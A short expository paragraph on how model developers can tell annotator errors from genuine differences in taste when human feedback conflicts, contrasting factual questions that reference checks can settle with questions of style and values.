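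When people's feedback conflicts, a developer who mistakes errors for differences in taste makes the model somewhat less accurate for everyone, while dismissing real differences in taste as errors gives the same minority the wrong answer every time. For questions of fact, the greater danger is accepting errors as taste, and a reference answer or an exact check can settle most disputes. No such check exists for questions of style, values or personal circumstances, so a developer needs evidence that people change their minds when asked again before dismissing their disagreement as noise.
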